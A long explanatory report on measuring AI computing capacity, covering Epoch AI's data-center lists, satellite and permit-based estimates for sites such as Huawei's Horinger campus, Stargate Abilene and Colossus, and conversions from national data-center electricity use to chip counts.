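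The 12 million figure may include some capacity that was still under construction. The 27% figure should not, because Epoch compares its list with compute that is already deployed. But 12 million is probably too low to be the full planned capacity of more than 60 sites, since Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater to reach 5 million H100e when complete, and one site in the United Arab Emirates to reach another 2 million. It is also possible that all 12 million were running and the 27% was out of date, in which case coverage would have been about 41%, close to Epoch's figure for September. The 46% figure is better to use than either 27% or 41%.

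The new list is more useful for studying individual sites than for comparing countries. Epoch mostly chooses sites by size but accepts smaller ones outside the United States, and it generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The list also misses many sites under 100 MW. A planned site is eligible only after construction has started. Buildings up to about 10 km apart can count as one data center even if no network connects them, so an entry isn't necessarily a cluster.

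China had three sites on the list in July, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data, still counts three among the 86 in September. Globaia attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has roughly 80,000 H100e, or 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Three sites of that size would have 240,000 H100e, about a ninth of the 2.2 million implied by China's official total for June 2026. National shares calculated from this list would therefore greatly understate China's share.

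### Plans counted as working machines

Planned clusters can add up to far more capacity than operating ones. The Federal Reserve's tables also count announced projects, which would raise American capacity from 1,401 exaflops in July 2025 to almost 41,000 by the end of 2030. The world total excluding China would be about 76,000 exaflops, or 77 million H100e at 16-bit precision. Federal Reserve staff left China out because they had too little information about its plans.

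According to a chart Voronoi published in 2026, the ten leading countries operate 496 major AI clusters with a combined 79 million H100e, about four times what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The chart uses Epoch's data, and its total is so close to the total for planned capacity that its creator probably forgot to filter out clusters that don't exist yet.

Regional shares of planned capacity can also change quickly. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) tracks proposals for sites of more than 100 MW. North America had 80% of the power proposed in 2025 but 64% in the first half of 2026, after developers announced more gigawatt-scale campuses in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Operating capacity could not have shifted that much in six months.

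### Countries with few sites

If a country has only one or two large sites, a list will contain either most of its compute or almost none of it. One Malaysian campus, which Epoch AI lists as *DayOne Nusajaya*, grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026. It now has almost 12 times as much compute as Pilz and colleagues found in the European Union in March 2025. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips.

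Size thresholds can exclude small countries from a list altogether. Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million H100e, so under the original 1% rule a new cluster would need 15,000 H100e to qualify. A national supercomputer with 10,000 H100s would not qualify, even if it had most of the country's AI compute. For clusters built after 2024, Epoch replaced the moving threshold with a fixed one of 1,000 H100e.

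In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) took a different approach that works better for small countries. They went through the locations of nine public cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market. These companies divide their infrastructure into regions, each a group of large, connected data centers, and customers can look up which chips a region offers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had accelerators suitable for training AI models.

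If a country is missing from this census, it is reasonable to conclude that none of the nine companies offered AI chips there. Its absence from a list based on news reports would be much weaker evidence. But the census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred accelerators counts as much as one with 100,000. It also leaves out the smaller cloud companies that make up the rest of the market, and private clusters such as Colossus 2.

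Hawkins and colleagues also recorded the nationality of each cloud company and of the company that designed its chips. A country can host data centers owned by its own companies and still depend entirely on American chips.

### How one project changes a country's rank

The United Arab Emirates shows how much a single project can matter. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* recorded no operating compute there in November 2026, but the site's contribution to the national total depends on what an analyst decides to count:

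| What counts | Compute at the site |
|---|---|
| Chips running in November 2026 | 0 |
| First two buildings, expected in December 2026 | 253,000 H100e |
| Epoch's projection for January 2028 | 2 million H100e |
| All 5 gigawatts, at the same compute per watt | 10 million H100e |

In the first two rows, the site has less compute than the campus in Malaysia. In the third, it has more than three times the campus's compute, or about as much as all of China had at the end of 2025. The figure in the fourth row is half of the compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then.

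Epoch's projection for the first two buildings relies on a satellite image from November 2025 and a comparison with another Emirati data center that was running more than a year late. Such sites could become harder to check because the *Stargate UAE* entry in Data Center Map, a commercial directory, now gives exact locations in parts of the Middle East only to paying clients.

The projection for 2028 also depends on export permission. According to Epoch, reported agreements suggest that the project's partners can acquire about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If those were all B300s, they would provide 250,000 H100e a year, almost exactly the capacity of the first two buildings. Even if later chips were twice as fast as a B300, importing the other 1.8 million H100e at 100,000 chips a year would take about three and a half years. Reaching 2 million by January 2028 would probably require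 the United States to allow many more chips.

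## Measuring a single site from images, permits and power filings

Huawei has not published the number of chips at its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's estimate of about 80,000 H100 equivalents is based mainly on the cooling units on the roofs. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a large AI data center has to release outdoors, usually through equipment big enough to count in a satellite image. Analysts can use the cooling equipment to estimate a rough limit on the power of the computers inside, and from that a rough number of chips.

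### From a building to a number of chips

Analysts often learn of a site from a company announcement or news story that names only a county or city. They then search images of the area for freshly cleared land and large new buildings. Epoch AI found a group of Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, and recognized them because they looked like Amazon buildings in Indiana. While searching for Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, Epoch's researchers also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

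From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, but it has cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation that connects it to the grid. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author also worked on Epoch's satellite data. Substations are harder to recognize in China and the United Arab Emirates, where they are often inside buildings.

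Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels about 10 meters wide, which is enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof went up. Counting cooling fans requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Recent images at that resolution cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

Epoch converts cooling units into power with a statistical model that it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can release from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The IT power is then:

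**IT power = number of cooling units × heat capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. To get facility power, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists their nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies 48,160 tons, or 212 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate. The ratio of cooling capacity to IT power should be between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, which puts the building's IT power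 between 175 and 210 MW.

Most estimates won't be this close. The same unit can release up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or as little as half, depending on its operating conditions. Where Epoch could compare its results with another figure, such as a known number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch had also used these cases to tune the model. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW.

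Those error sizes apply only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The next step is to divide the power among the chips:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × overhead for the rest of the IT equipment)**

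For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch sets this overhead at 1.74. A building with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 72,000 chips rated at 800 watts (100,000,000 W ÷ 800 W ÷ 1.74). Images don't show which chips a building contains, so unless the owner has disclosed the model, Epoch assumes they are whatever the owner was buying a few months before the building opened, and converts those chips to H100e.

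### Huawei's campus in Horinger

The Horinger campus has three zones: West, South and North. Epoch bought high-resolution images of all three (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). The zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, so an analyst who went by floor area would have assigned each building about the same number of chips.

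The cooling is very different, though. One building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, its neighbor had no visible cooling at all, and neither changed for at least six months. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye thought the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded it.

That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West and two in the South, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. The next question was which of them were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. Others showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and a moving blade is in a different place each time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the buildings as follows:

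| Date | Evidence | Running IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Moving fans at Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1, but a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | Moving fans and parked cars at Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Moving fans at Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice that Building 2 had passed a completion step in September, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |

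In February 2025, Building 4 was structurally complete except for several cooling towers. An analyst who started counting it then would have been about 15 months early.

The capacity in use is well below the four buildings' total of 286 MW, partly because Building 2 isn't running yet. Epoch also multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district that includes the campus. This reduces the total for all four buildings to about 217 MW (286 × 0.76), and excluding Building 2 leaves 170 MW.

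Cottier and Bye inferred each building's chips from what Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gave a mix of Ascend 910Cs and 910Bs for Building 1 and only 910Cs for the others. The three running buildings would hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with each chip using about 1,500 watts, including its share of the other IT equipment. Together the chips provide 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

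The upper end of that interval is almost four times the lower end. Changing one assumption at a time shows where most of the uncertainty comes from:

| Assumption | Compute |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 81,000 H100e |
| Cooling model 1.4 times too high | 58,000 H100e |
| Cooling model 1.4 times too low | 113,000 H100e |
| Racks half full | 53,000 H100e |
| Racks completely full | 107,000 H100e |
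| Building 5 not yet running | 41,000 H100e |

Building 5 makes the biggest single difference to the estimate. It accounts for almost half of the power, and Epoch counts it as running mainly because one August image shows moving fans. The fans could also move during a test, or with only some of the servers installed. Rack use is the next largest source of error on the low side. The 76% figure is an average for a whole district, probably including ordinary data centers, and Huawei's AI halls could be much emptier. They can't be more than 100% full, which may partly explain why the published interval extends proportionally further below the estimate than above it.

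Cottier and Bye checked the result against Epoch's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used 11% to 12% of them, which is plausible for one of the largest AI data centers in China. But the check is weak, because the top of the interval, 141,000 H100e, would take about 186,000 910Cs, or a fifth of sales, and would also pass. Nor is the check independent, because Epoch used the same sales figures to decide which chips to assume were in the buildings.

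Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, if Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100e. Counting only the uncertainty in Horinger's estimate, the range is 3% to 13%. With the more recent figure of 1.5 million H100e for Colossus 2, the central estimate falls to about 5%.

### Abilene: a site with documents

There are many more public records for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe developed it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus's eight buildings at 103 MW of IT power each, or 824 MW in total, and their combined computing capacity at about 1.02 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

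Company statements are the best evidence of the site's size. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said on an earnings call that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, totaling 618 MW. That is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported. The match shows that both companies were reporting IT power, but it isn't an independent measurement because they are partners.

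Epoch AI compared six sources for facility power, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Eight such buildings would draw 1,176 MW, which matches the 1.2 GW in *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy analytics firm Cleanview. The figures of 824 MW for IT power and 1.2 GW for facility power therefore describe the same campus.

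#### When the buildings started running

Dates in the documents often conflicted with the images. Crusoe announced that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was live on September 30, 2025. An image from four days earlier showed neatly parked cars at Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment at Building 2. Epoch counted only Building 1, for a total of 127,000 H100e instead of 255,000 for both buildings. It dated Building 2 to December 24, the planned completion date for its data halls in a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. An image from mid-January was consistent with that date.

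A filing was less reliable for Building 4. The building's due date had passed by March 24, 2026, and it looked complete in an image from that day, but few cars were parked outside. On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch moved the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

Epoch's November 1 start date for Buildings 7 and 8 is still partly a guess. Epoch chose it because Building 8 seemed about as far along in March as Building 3 had been in September. If the two buildings are late, the campus has 764,000 H100e rather than 1.02 million.

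#### What the power filings show

Developers usually need an air permit for diesel generators and gas turbines, so a permit can reveal a project early. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene five months before the public announcement of Stargate, and Texas approved it within six days.

The 360 MW would have been a poor estimate of the site's load. It is less than a third of the campus's peak demand of 1,176 MW, because the campus also has a grid connection. It is also unclear how much the plant runs. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) reports that the permits allow the turbines to run continuously, while Crusoe said it would use them only for backup. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* presents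 the turbines as a replacement for diesel backup generators, but the site also has 62 of those.

The public version of a permit application may omit megawatts. Crusoe has applied for more generating equipment at Abilene, and a summary from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality lists only tons of pollution. An analyst could compare those emissions with the ones in the agency's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for five existing turbines, which total 170.5 MW. The new equipment would emit about 7 times as much of some pollutants and over 10 times as much of others, which suggests a capacity of 1.2 to 1.8 GW. This estimate is rough because the application for the five existing turbines assumes that they sometimes burn diesel. The Texas Tribune reports plans for 41 more turbines, which would total 1.4 GW if they were the same size as the existing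 five.

Even a correct figure for the new turbines wouldn't show how many chips Abilene will have. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI has pulled out of the campus's expansion.

Substations limit how much power a site can take from the grid. Abilene started with a 200 MW substation, which Epoch judged sufficient for the first two buildings. That is roughly enough for their IT power, but each building could draw 147 MW, for a total of 294 MW. The five gas turbines already in place could have supplied the rest, so counting only the substation would have understated how much the site could run.

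Tax-abatement agreements can reveal a project's cost and phases before construction has gone far. Filings for Crusoe's Goodnight site in the Texas Panhandle described a $29 billion project in two phases, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. At the typical cost given by Epoch, about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power including chips, $29 billion would buy a little under 1 GW. If that sum excludes servers that a tenant would own, the site could be much larger. Crusoe later amended the filings to add gas turbines and batteries, but the new versions left out other details.

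### Colossus: utilities, turbines and a disputed gigawatt

xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, built Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory in Memphis. In 2024 the local utility published an annotated satellite image that gave one substation a capacity of 8 MW and a planned one 150 MW. A later image showed a third substation about as big as the planned one, from which the Federation of American Scientists' study inferred another 150 MW. The utility's own announcement agreed, with a total of 300 MW for the site.

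The grid alone could not power all the computers at Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 340 MW of IT power, or about 480 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. The grid supplies 300 MW and the remaining gas turbines add 198 MW, just enough to meet that demand. An analyst who had only the utility's figure would have estimated 214 MW of IT power (300 MW / 1.4), 37% below Epoch AI's figure.

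Elon Musk, who runs both companies, said the site had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s, which makes 275,000 H100e. Anthropic, which rents the whole site, put it at more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. Since these statements already give the site's size, the images mostly help with timing. In September 2025 they showed that workers had removed some chillers before the replacement cooling towers were ready, so Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e until November. The chips were presumably still there, but the site couldn't cool all of them.

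Musk claimed in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch could find only 350 MW of cooling in images of the site. Even in winter, that was too little for the 550,000 Blackwell GPUs the site was supposed to have. Epoch did not expect the site to reach 1 GW until May.

SpaceX's later filings for its stock-market listing support Epoch. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes them as describing a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors using 210 MW, a second of 110,000 GB300s using 220 MW, and a next phase of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch matches the first cluster to images from October 2025 and the second to images from April 2026, so in January the site probably had only the first cluster, with about a quarter of the claimed power.

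The company's figures in the filings also matched an earlier outside estimate almost exactly. In 2025, according to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that xAI had installed 200 MW of cooling at Colossus 2, enough for about 110,000 GB200s.

Epoch made three estimates of the site's IT power in June 2026:

| Basis | IT power |
|---|---|
| Chips listed in SpaceX's filing | 946 MW |
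| Gas turbines | about 900 MW |
| Cooling equipment | about 850 MW |

The highest figure is only 11% above the lowest, which is good agreement for methods this rough. But the chip figure assumes that SpaceX had finished its next phase on time, and the presence of turbines and chillers doesn't prove that it had. SpaceX's *S-1/A* gives about 1.0 GW of "compute power" for the two Colossus sites combined. Subtracting roughly 300 MW for Colossus 1 leaves 700 MW for Colossus 2, compared with about 830 MW in Epoch's estimate on the same basis. The filing's figure may be lower because SpaceX wrote it before finishing the expansion.

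#### Permits for turbines that weren't there

Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026, so its generators limited what it could run. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted 59 temporary turbines in satellite images from that month, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW. Campaign groups that sued xAI in April had believed there were 33, and the Mississippi regulator later confirmed 46.

None of xAI's 59 turbines had a permanent permit, because the regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year. The regulator had issued a permit for 41 other turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none of them. An analyst relying on that permit would have estimated the site's power nearly correctly, but only by coincidence. At Colossus 1 in 2025, relying on permits would have led to an undercount, since they covered 15 turbines and aerial photographs showed 35.

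Suppliers' accounts can fill some of these gaps. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* used disclosures by Solaris, a listed company that rents turbines to xAI, to calculate that xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris' 1,700 MW order book, or about 1,140 MW. About 240 MW of that was at Colossus 1, and a joint venture between Solaris and xAI would own the rest.

### What the images and filings miss

Developers often file under unfamiliar names. The Abilene site appears in Texas air permits as the "Longhorn Data Center", and the applicant for one of those permits is the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. A search for OpenAI or Stargate could miss these filings. For another Texas project, the permit applicant was a holding company, Westline TX Holdings. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Dove Creek Data Center Has Applied for a TCEQ Permit* links that project to the developer Beacon Data Centers. Nondisclosure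 agreements with local officials make such links harder to find.

Permit filings are easier to find by location than by applicant name. The two Abilene applications have different applicants but the same coordinates and state identification number. That number also appears on the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Application for Permit Revision/Renewal* (2025), which records a transfer of ownership, so an analyst who has found one filing can use the number to find the others.

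Backup generator capacity can understate the load of the largest AI data centers. Operators have often bought enough generators to run the whole site, but Epoch warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less. Emissions estimates can also mislead. One Texas data center expected to emit 249.1 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the 250 tons that would have triggered stricter permitting, and another expected 99.8 tons in an area with a limit of 100. Floodlight, the nonprofit newsroom that produced the story in The Texas Tribune, found that more than half of the 38 or so data centers it examined had given estimates just below a threshold. Those estimates probably reflect the permitting rules more than the size of the sites.

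It can be hard to tell who owns or uses the equipment on a shared campus. A substation beside a data hall may supply a neighboring facility, and a cloud company may divide a building among several customers without announcing it. This uncertainty affects estimates by owner or user more than estimates by location, since the chips are in the same country either way.

Some data centers are hard to measure from overhead images because too little of their equipment is visible. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans, and Epoch's cooling model doesn't work on it, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Small data centers inside ordinary commercial buildings are even harder to measure, because analysts may never think to look at them.

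Gaps between satellite images make start dates uncertain. Epoch has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, but its timeline has none between June 2025 and March 2026. If a building had started running in that period, Epoch could have dated the start only to within nine months. Clouds cause similar gaps in rainy regions. Thermal images might help show which buildings are running. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them with pixels as small as 3.5 meters, but the published estimates for Horinger, Abilene and Colossus rely mostly on ordinary images.

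### Why some countries are easier to measure

Satellites can photograph any country, but the documents used to correct estimates from those images are much easier to find in some countries than in others. At Abilene, analysts had permits, a state construction filing and an earnings call, and the highest of their six estimates of power per building was less than 1.4 times the lowest. At Horinger, they had Huawei's technical documents, a local government notice and a district-wide figure for rack use.

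Access to records varies even within the United States. Local governments typically have online permit databases, but Texas grants minor air permits without public notice, and an exemption in Mississippi kept dozens of turbines out of the permit records. Utilities and listed companies often disclose the missing information because they have to answer to customers or investors. A private company that generates its own power and owns its own chips could leave very few public records.

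Where documents are scarce, images are most useful for checking announcements. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna said that a 100 MW data center in Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. The steel was still going up in August, by which time Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Free images were enough for the Federation of American Scientists' study to follow the construction, because the question was whether a building existed, not how many chips it had.

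The chips are also harder to identify in some countries. Analysts can usually assume that an American cloud company uses recent Nvidia chips or its own. A Chinese operator might have Ascends, older Nvidia chips bought legally or newer ones smuggled in, and the building would look much the same from above. Huawei almost certainly uses its own chips at Horinger. But if another company filled a similar campus with smuggled Blackwell chips, 170 MW of IT power would provide about 210,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio of compute to power, more than two and a half times the estimate for Horinger.

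## National electricity use and data-center capacity

Satellite images and permits can show the size of a single site, but a country may have thousands of data centers, most of them too small for anyone to study individually. Estimates for a whole country therefore usually start from electricity. Annual totals are in terawatt-hours (TWh), a unit of energy, while capacity is in megawatts or gigawatts (GW), which are units of power. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

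**average draw = annual electricity use ÷ 8,760 hours**

The most widely quoted world estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Dividing 485,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 55 GW.

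The world's data-center capacity is higher than 55 GW, because few sites run at full power all year. The power that goes to AI chips is much lower, because most data centers do other work.

### Adding up servers

The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, both work from the bottom up. They buy estimates of server shipments from market research firms and calculate how much electricity the servers use. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, describe the Berkeley Lab method:

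1. Add each year's shipments to the servers already installed, and subtract those that have reached the end of their assumed life. For servers with AI accelerators, this is five years.
2. Estimate the average power of each type of server.
3. Multiply the number of servers by their average power and by 8,760 hours, then add storage and networking equipment.
4. Multiply by PUE to include cooling and electrical losses.

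The average power in step 2 depends on how busy the servers are:

**average power = power when busy × share of time busy + idle power × share of time idle**

A server rated at 10 kilowatts (kW) might draw 8 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. It would average 6.8 kW if it trains models and is busy 80% of the time, but 3.2 kW if it answers users' requests and is busy 20% of the time. Berkeley Lab assumes these busy shares for 2030, as well as idle power equal to a fifth of the rating. The 8 kW figure is illustrative.

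Smith and colleagues assumed in their previous report that inference servers were busy 40% of the time. They lowered the figure after industry experts told them that operators install enough servers for peak hours, which leaves many idle at other times. No published measurements establish the actual share.

Assumptions about how busy servers are and how much power they draw when idle can greatly change the electricity total without changing the number of chips. Smith and colleagues' central forecast for US data centers is 649 TWh in 2030. If inference servers are busy 30% of the time and AI servers idle at 30% of their rated power, the forecast rises to 782 TWh with the same equipment. An analyst who measured 782 TWh but used the central assumptions would overestimate the number of AI servers by almost 30%.

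The research firm IDC estimates worldwide but not national shipments of custom chips such as Google's TPUs, so Smith and colleagues assigned all of them to the United States, although Google runs some abroad. IDC has also reduced its figures for GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024, which is one reason Berkeley Lab has lowered its estimates of electricity use for those years.

### Reading the meters

Ireland's Central Statistics Office calculates data-center electricity use from the top down by adding up meter readings. Irish data centers used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23% of all metered electricity, an average draw of 0.87 GW. This method needs no assumptions about shipments, utilization or PUE.

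The difficult part is finding the data centers, because the meter records don't label them. The CSO searches customer names for known operators, consults industry reports and websites, and checks what business each very large customer is in. It could easily miss a small server room in an office building. Grid meters also don't record electricity a site generates itself, so this method would have missed Colossus 2 in May 2026, when it ran entirely on its own generators.

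An annual electricity total reflects average power draw over the year, so even a perfectly accurate total doesn't match a year-end count of chips when data centers are growing. Irish data centers drew an average of 0.90 GW in the last quarter of 2025, 3% above their average for the year. The gap is larger where growth is faster. The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. Steady growth at that rate would put their year-end power draw about 20% above the annual average.

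The European Union requires data centers with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use, according to the European Commission, which publishes totals on an online dashboard. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* reports that only about 770 sites, roughly 36% of those eligible, did so in the first round. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) finds that confidentiality concerns compromised the second round.

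Scaling up such partial data is risky because the missing sites may differ from those that reported. If the 770 sites reported a total of 20 TWh, dividing by 36% would give 56 TWh for all eligible sites. But if the missing sites used half as much electricity on average as the reporting sites, the true total would be 38 TWh.

### The latest national figures

| Place | Main estimate for 2025 | Average draw | Other estimates for 2025 |
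|---|---|---|---|
| World | 485 TWh | 55 GW | up to 570 TWh |
| United States | 234 TWh | 27 GW | about 226 TWh |
| China | 170 TWh | 19 GW | 120–210 TWh |
| European Union | about 65 TWh | 7 GW | |

The higher world figure comes from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, which estimates that data centers used nearly 2% of the world's electricity (Storrow 2026, *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*). The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives a world total of 28,600 TWh, and 2% of that is about 570 TWh. The IEA's estimate for data centers, 485 TWh, is 1.7% of the total.

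Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and that their use grew 22% in 2025, to 234 TWh. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* forecasts that US data-center consumption will rise by 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies about 185 TWh in 2024. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes about half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025 to data centers. Adding that share, roughly 41 TWh, to the 2024 figure gives 226 TWh for 2025. The Smith and IEA estimates are close but not independent, because both start from server shipments.

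Estimates for China vary much more. Liao (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, reports the National Energy Administration's official figure of 170 TWh, or 1.6% of national electricity use. According to *China's Data Center Power Demand Could Quadruple by 2030*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the share at about 2%, which would be around 210 TWh. At the low end, Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* forecasts 289 TWh in 2030 after growth of 19% a year, which implies about 120 TWh in 2025. The firms may define data centers differently.

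The disagreement over China also affects the world total. The IEA's regional forecast implies that Chinese data centers used 103 TWh in 2024. If their use then grew at the world rate of 17%, they account for about 120 TWh of the IEA's world total of 485 TWh. Replacing that 120 TWh with the official Chinese figure would raise the world total by 50 TWh, or 10%.

The EU figure is the roughest of the four. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* relays a Reuters report that data centers use 2.5% of the EU's electricity and had 12 GW of capacity in 2025. If the EU uses about 2,600 TWh of electricity a year, its data centers use about 65 TWh.

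### AI's share of the power

The IEA's forecasts make it possible to work out roughly how much electricity AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Kauf (2026), in the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows their consumption tripling by 2030 while that of conventional data centers grows by 40%. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 TWh. If AI-focused sites used *x* TWh in 2025, then:

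**3*x* + 1.4 × (485 − *x*) = 950**

This gives 169 TWh for AI-focused sites, or 35% of the total. If "triple" was rounded down from 3.2 times, they used 151 TWh, or 31%. A third is a reasonable working figure for their share.

AI chips use less than a third of the electricity, because an AI-focused data center also contains storage, networking equipment and ordinary servers. Smith and colleagues count AI servers separately from the buildings that house them. They expect these servers to use 55% of US data-center electricity in 2030, excluding the power needed to cool them.

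### From chips to power

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and would draw over 10 GW. That is about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the 700 watts of an actual H100.

The 10 GW covers only the chips. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 H100s, the other equipment in and around the servers raised the power by a factor of 1.6. At that ratio, the 15 million H100e need 16 GW of IT power. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American facilities serving AI equipment, which brings the total to about 18 GW. The total would be 23 GW at a PUE of 1.45, their average for all US data centers.

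These figures are for equipment running at full power. If it averages 70% of its rated power, the 18 GW falls to 13 GW, or 112 TWh a year. At 50%, it falls to 9 GW, or 80 TWh.

### From power to chips

Going in the other direction, an analyst who divided the world's 55 GW by 670 watts would get 83 million H100e, about four times as many as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. A better calculation removes everything that isn't an AI chip:

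1. Take a third of the 55.4 GW as AI's share, which leaves 18.5 GW.
2. Divide by a PUE of 1.145 to get 16.1 GW of IT power.
3. Divide by 1.6 to remove the other IT equipment, leaving 10.1 GW for the chips.
4. Divide by 70% to convert average draw into rated power, which gives 14.4 GW.
5. Divide by about 670 watts per H100e to get 22 million H100e.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, even when only one of them changes:

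| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| As above | 22 million H100e |
| PUE of 1.45 | 17 million |
| AI's share is a quarter | 16 million |
| Equipment averages 50% of rated power | 30 million |
| Equipment averages 100% of rated power | 15 million |
| All chips as efficient as those at OpenAI's Abilene campus | 29 million |
| All chips as efficient as those at Huawei's Horinger campus | 11 million |

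Lower utilization raises the estimate because it takes more chips to account for the same electricity.

According to Epoch's later sales figures, chipmakers had sold just under 10 million H100e by the end of 2024 and about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the average stock during 2025 was around 15 million. The central result of 22 million is almost 50% higher. The equipment would have had to run at full power all year to account for the difference, which is implausible given Berkeley Lab's assumption that inference servers are idle most of the time. More likely, much of the electricity at AI-focused data centers goes to equipment other than the chips Epoch counts.

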